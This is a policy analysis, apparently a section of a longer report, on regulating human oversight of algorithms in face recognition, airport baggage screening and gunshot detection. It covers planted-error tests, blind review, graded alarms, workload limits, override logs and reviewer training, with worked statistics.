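Green proposes that developers test whether human oversight of an algorithm works. They would first study how members of the public use the algorithm in a quick, cheap laboratory experiment, then repeat the study with practitioners. An agency could adopt the algorithm only if it improved people's decisions and they could oversee it as expected. Until the studies showed this, Green would assume that the oversight does not work.

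*Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a RAND Corporation report by Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023), lists the combined effect of human and algorithm error among its open concerns but makes no specific recommendations. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective.

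The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests doing this by regularly planting anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. It is a voluntary self-assessment tool from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Threat image projection already does something similar at airports.

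According to the College of Policing, British police can measure how often live facial recognition finds people on a watchlist by adding officers or staff to a "Blue Watchlist" and counting the alerts when they walk past the camera. This tests only the software. To test officers' responses as well, a force would have to pass some of these alerts, mixed with false ones, to colleagues who do not know about the test.

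Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that staff catch at least 95% of the machine's errors. If they really catch only 95%, the chance that they catch all *n* planted errors is 0.95 to the power *n*. This chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so staff must catch 59 out of 59. A longer test can allow a few failures:

| Planted errors | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if staff catch 97% | Chance of passing if staff catch 99% |
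|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 23% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 28% | 87% |

Almost half of the teams that catch 99% of errors would fail the shortest test. An agency also needs separate tests for false positives and misses, because someone who is good at rejecting false alarms may be bad at finding what the machine missed. Suppose an airport adds fictional items to 2.9% of images and leaves one in five of those items without a red frame. A screener who views 200 images an hour would need about 51 hours to see 59 unframed items.

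A 95% standard is probably too high for bombs that a detector misses. In Huegli and colleagues' 2022 experiment, screeners found at best about 40% of the bombs the detector had not marked. A regulator could instead require the officers and the machine together to outperform the machine alone. But proving a modest improvement takes a large test. Testers would need about 900 targets for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 80% to 85%.

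A single test also cannot show how officers' behaviour changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials dealt with this problem. They propose randomly dividing reviewers among four arrangements. Some always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop using it at different times. Researchers can then estimate:

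- the immediate effect, which is the change when people first use the tool;
- the habituation effect, which is the further change after repeated use;
- the global effect, which is the sum of the two;
- the skilling effect, which is how people who lose the tool compare with people who never had it.

For example, screeners might find 60% of threats without a detector, 75% when they first use one, and 65% after six months of use. The immediate effect is +15 percentage points, the habituation effect is −10, and the global effect is +5. A one-week trial would measure an effect of about 15 points. A trial that switches the tool on and off from case to case can also mislead, because using the tool may change how people judge the cases without it.

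*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is "effective". Green raises a different objection to his own proposal, which is that successful tests could make it harder to oppose systems he considers unjust even when they are accurate.

Some tests would also be dangerous. A planted gun alert must never reach armed officers, so testers should send it to the reviewer and block it from going further.

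### Let the reviewer judge first

In 2015, Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking, a procedure for forensic laboratories. The examiner studies the crime scene evidence and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's sample, and must document any later change of mind. In face recognition, a reviewer would compare the photographs and record a judgment before seeing the software's score or ranking. Software that returns a list of candidates would show them in random order.

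The evidence for this is promising but indirect. Fingerprint examiners favoured whichever print was at the top of a shuffled list, and combining independent judgments gave the best results in the study led by NIST. In a 2021 experiment on other kinds of decisions, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried several ways of making people think before they accepted a computer's advice, such as asking for their own answer first. These reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

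The main drawback is the time required. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 50 shuffled candidates, the search takes 25 minutes. That is reasonable before an arrest, but too slow for an officer with a queue of travellers. Shuffling also hides the algorithm's ranking, which is often useful. At a baggage checkpoint, hiding the red frame would remove much of the detector's benefit.

A regulator would also have to decide what happens after the reviewer sees the score, since the volunteers in Carragher and Hancock's study often overruled an algorithm that was more accurate than they were. Using a fixed formula to combine the reviewer's judgment with the algorithm's would prevent this.

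EDPS asks for the opposite, that the system display a confidence score with its output. The two are compatible if reviewers see the score only after recording their own judgment. The checklist also calls for organizations to test operators periodically without the system, which would show whether their skills have declined.

For decisions with serious consequences, EDPS wants more than one person to review the case independently. The second reviewer should not know the first one's answer, for the same reason that the first should not know the machine's. The agency must also decide in advance what to do when they disagree. If two reviewers erred independently at the rates of Howard and colleagues' unaided volunteers, requiring both to approve a match would accept 49% of true matches and 4% of false ones. Requiring only one approval would accept 91% of true matches and 34% of false ones. EDPS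 recommends a documented tie-breaking process and a record of how often reviewers disagree.

### Use graded alarms where tests support them

An ordinary alarm looks the same whether the detector is nearly certain or barely above its threshold. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, has several levels that show how confident the detector is. It gives the operator more information, so an ideal operator should do at least as well with it as with an ordinary alarm.

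In a 2014 study by Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey, participants handled alarms while doing another task, sometimes with the option of checking each alarm. People trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often and did better at both tasks when the alarms were graded rather than binary. Checking alarms hurt performance on the other task only when the alarms were binary. This suggests that graded alarms helped people decide which alarms deserved their attention.

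*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) found a less favourable result in a simulated subway checkpoint. Eighteen graduate students at Tsinghua University searched X-ray images for guns, knives, scissors and cutters, with up to nine seconds for each image. Thirty percent of the images contained one of these items. The students used an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. Each student judged 100 images with a binary alarm, which showed "Danger" or "Safe", and 100 with a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases in which the aid was less confident.

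Students using the 90% reliable aid did significantly worse with graded alarms (*d'* of 1.87) than with binary alarms (about 2.8). The aid alone scored 2.56. With the 70% and 80% reliable aids, the two types of alarm did not differ significantly. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids, but bases this mostly on the students' ratings and interviews, and most of the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

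Six students per group is too few to settle the matter. Zhou also excluded a student who was less accurate than the aid, which probably makes the combined results look better than they were. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had a second task, while Zhou's could give each image their full attention, so graded alarms may help mainly when people have to choose what to check.

The wording of the levels can also mislead. The table shows how often each message from the 90% reliable aid would accompany a forbidden item, first in Zhou's experiment and then in the 1,000-bag example, where 3% of bags hold one:

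| Message | Share with an item, 30% prevalence | Share with an item, 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 89% | 37% |
| Warning | 43% | 5% |
| Possible safe | 22% | 2% |
| Safe | 2% | 0.1% |

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary search, a screener should search any bag with more than a 1% chance of holding a prohibited item. That includes bags marked "Possible safe", even though the label suggests they don't need a search. A regulator that allows graded alarms should require agencies to base each label on its PPV in the field and to test the labels with the people who will use them.

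Zhou also tried hiding all the images that the aid judged safe. Students with the 90% reliable aid liked this, and it would have saved them from looking at about two thirds of the images. But the aid would have hidden one forbidden item in ten, leaving the students no chance of finding it.

### Send flagged bags straight to a second check

CASRA and Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports send every flagged bag to a second check instead of letting a screener clear it on screen. Their experiments support this because screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives and on bombs packed in electronic devices inside bags. The second check also gives the officer better evidence, such as a trace test result or the bag's contents, than an X-ray image does.

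The time officers spend checking alarms depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose a checkpoint screens 200 bags an hour, 10% of harmless bags trigger an alarm, and each check takes three minutes. Nearly all bags are harmless, so there are about 20 false alarms an hour, and checking them takes one officer the full hour. If the officer spent 15 seconds on each alarm, the checks would take only five minutes.

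One officer would not be enough even in this example, because alarms come at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a check begins is

wait = *u* × *s* / [2(1 − *u*)]

where *u* is the share of the hour that checks take up and *s* is the length of a check. For one officer, this gives:

| False alarm rate | Checks an hour | Share of hour taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
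| 5% | 10 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 8% | 16 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 9% | 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 10% | 20 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

A small reduction in the false alarm rate can therefore greatly shorten queues. With a second officer, the average wait at a 10% false alarm rate would be less than a minute, but the airport would have to pay for an extra person at every such checkpoint, so CASRA considers direct checks practical only at low false alarm rates.

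Direct checks could also move the cry-wolf effect to the next officer, who may start to search carelessly after checking 20 harmless bags an hour. The experiments ended when the screener accepted or rejected the bag, so they did not measure how often this happens. Officers at the second check should also search the whole bag, in case the alarm marked the wrong spot.

### Require independent evidence before an arrest or armed stop

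The Federation of American Scientists suggests that lawmakers require corroborating evidence before police arrest someone identified by face recognition or put that person in a line-up. Detroit already has such a rule. The main evidence for requiring corroboration is the wrongful arrests, many of which followed a line-up that tested only whether the suspect looked like the culprit.

Evidence is independent if it does not rely on the suspect's resemblance to the culprit. A phone record that places the suspect near the crime would count, but a detective's or witness's opinion that the faces match would not. Police would also have to look for evidence against the match, such as an alibi or a clear difference in height.

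Written guidelines may not be enough. New York police must treat a match only as a lead, and a special unit checks the quality of the photograph and reviews the results. Officers still arrested Trevis Williams, even though his height and weight didn't match the suspect's description. The Federation suggests consequences for breaking the rules, such as excluding the resulting evidence from court. It also suggests telling the defence when police used face recognition, as Maryland requires, since defendants cannot challenge a search they don't know about.

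The duty would leave some crimes unsolved, because a match is sometimes the only lead. A judge who excludes evidence may also free a guilty person. Maryland limits some of the harm from false matches in another way, by allowing police to use face recognition only for certain serious crimes. Montana and Utah require a warrant for a face recognition search.

People disagree about how much corroboration would achieve. The Federation quotes a commentator who argues that a simple policy of "additional confirmation" would probably remove most of the risk of discrimination, but replies that people often cannot correct the software's errors because they have trouble with the same faces. INCLO's *Policing FRT*, from a network of civil liberties organizations, argues that even perfectly accurate face recognition would threaten privacy and the right to protest. Corroboration can reduce wrongful arrests,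 but it does not address those threats.

Armed stops need a different rule, because officers can't spend days gathering evidence when someone may have a gun. But they can look at the image or ask someone who has seen it. In Baltimore County, school safety staff recognized the bag of crisps within about two minutes. Police could set off immediately, receive the image on the way, and be required to look at it before drawing their guns unless they see a threat themselves. A cancellation should automatically reach everyone who received the original alert. These rules would prevent some armed stops without delaying the response to a real gun, but reviewers could still cancel a true alert by mistake.

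### Limit alerts to what staff can handle

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties while someone is overseeing a system, and rest periods after difficult decisions. The evidence from Manzey and colleagues' experiments with students and from dispatchers on the southwest border is good reason to try these measures.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), also from EDPS, describes what can happen without such limits. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could overrule the algorithm, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some managers also discouraged or forbade overrides.

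For years, ISA-18.2, a standard for alarm systems in the process industries, has treated about six alarms an hour as acceptable for one operator and about 12 as the most that an operator can manage. In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, told them to identify their most important alarms and set policies for managing them, but it did not limit the number of alarms.

The border figures fit the industrial guideline well. Staff in an average northern sector received about six sensor alerts an hour and explained nearly all of them, while staff in an average southwest sector received about 82 an hour and left most of them unexplained. The comparison is rough because a sector may have more than one dispatcher.

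Regulators should base the limit on alerts per hour on how long each alert takes to check, rather than simply copy the figure of six an hour. A plant operator may have to work out what has gone wrong and prevent an accident, while a screener may need only seconds to recognize a bottle of shampoo. An investigator may need days for one tip about child abuse. For example, if checks may take up at most 80% of an officer's hour and each lasts three minutes, the limit is 16 alerts an hour.

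An agency that reaches the limit must hire more staff, let the remaining alerts wait, or raise the alert threshold and accept more misses. The regulator should require the agency to report how many alerts nobody reviewed. Otherwise, the agency could meet the limit by discarding the rest.

### Log overrides and look for misses

An override is a decision that goes against the system's output. Green wants agencies to track overrides, for example to see whether officials treat racial groups differently. The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override and auditing a sample of decisions, such as 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes.

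The number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. Few overrides may mean that the machine is accurate or that nobody checks it, while many may mean that officers catch many errors or that they reject correct answers, as Carragher and Hancock's volunteers did. The override log is useful only if the agency later finds out whether the officer or the machine was right.

Targets can also distort behaviour. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to look for overpaid welfare benefits. According to EDPS, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and many staff processed the notices without a proper review. If an agency rewarded overrides instead, officers could start rejecting correct results to show that they are paying attention.

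To find misses, someone has to examine cases the system cleared. In the 1,000-bag example, the detector clears 879 bags, of which six hold test items. A random 10% sample of the cleared bags would contain 88 bags and, on average, 0.6 test items. With one bomb in a million bags, the sample would almost never contain one. Airports therefore need to plant test items. Random samples are more useful for child abuse tips, where a larger share of the uninvestigated cases may be real.

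Cities can also estimate how many shootings their sensors miss by comparing confirmed alerts with 911 calls. In June 2023, New York officers confirmed 122 gunshot alerts, and the New York City Comptroller found that nobody had called 911 about 33 of these shootings, or 27%. If people are equally likely to call about shootings that the sensors miss, and the city learns of those only from calls, then the 213 known misses in Manhattan in 2022 would be about 73% of all misses there, for a total of about 290.

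This estimate could easily be wrong. It applies one month's citywide figure to another year in Manhattan, and patrol officers report some misses too. Both the sensors and the neighbours may also miss quiet gunshots, which would make the real total higher. But the method costs little because the city already has the records.

### Train reviewers on the system's errors

EDPS recommends training that covers the system's limits and automation bias, with exercises based on known failures. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters, shows what can happen without training. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Federal Trade Commission found that the company had not taught staff how to interpret alerts, warned them that matches could be wrong, or kept track of false alerts. Employees followed and searched customers, including an 11-year-old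 girl, because of bad matches.

Telling people how a system works may not help them find its errors. A written explanation did not improve detection in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment with X-ray images. In a 2021 study described by EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When a recommendation was wrong, a simple explanation made their choices less accurate, possibly because it made the bad advice more convincing.

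Reviewers probably need practice on real cases, including wrong matches and missed items, with feedback after each one. In White and colleagues' study, passport officers who used face recognition software daily still performed worse than trained examiners. Training every reviewer to the examiners' level would be expensive, so agencies could instead test applicants and send the difficult cases to the best reviewers.

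Practice on bursts of images with many targets helped people find more targets but also led them to raise more false alarms. Training should therefore include long runs of harmless cases, and assessments should count both misses and false alarms.

Skill is not enough if the employer wants a different result. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A police detective whose superiors care mainly about arrests may likewise ignore training about weak matches.

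The EDPS also warns against using people to compensate for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organization should fix it before using it.

### Where the duties conflict

INCLO points out that no threshold eliminates all errors. A regulator that limits only false positives or only false negatives encourages agencies and vendors to accept more of the other.

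New York City's gunshot detection contract penalizes the company only for missed gunshots, which gives it a significant incentive to over-report, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. Brad Lander, then the comptroller, suggested reducing the fee if, for example, more than half of the alerts do not relate to a confirmed shooting, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*.

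That target would be very demanding. Officers confirmed 122 of the 940 alerts in June 2023, so the company would have had to drop at least 696 alerts while keeping every confirmed one. Many of the dropped alerts might have been real shootings that left no evidence. A contract that penalized both false alerts and misses would be fairer, but the city would first have to decide how many wasted trips it would accept to avoid missing one shooting.

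Publishing error rates can also conflict with security. Suppose a baggage detector finds 95% of three types of explosive but only 35% of a fourth, for an average hit rate of 80%. An attacker who saw the separate figures would choose the fourth type and be much less likely to be caught. Airports therefore have good reason to keep the separate figures secret, along with the results of covert tests that reveal a specific weakness.

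This does not justify keeping every figure secret. Publishing the number of alarms per officer and the total time spent on false alarms would help an attacker little. Independent auditors with security clearance could see the detailed hit rates and report publicly whether the airport met its standard. The case for secrecy is weaker still for gunshot alerts. The New York City Comptroller found nothing inherently confidential in the figures it wanted police to publish, and a city can release them without revealing where the sensors are. For face recognition, publishing how often police identify the wrong person would not help a wanted person avoid the cameras, but publishing which disguises defeat the software might.
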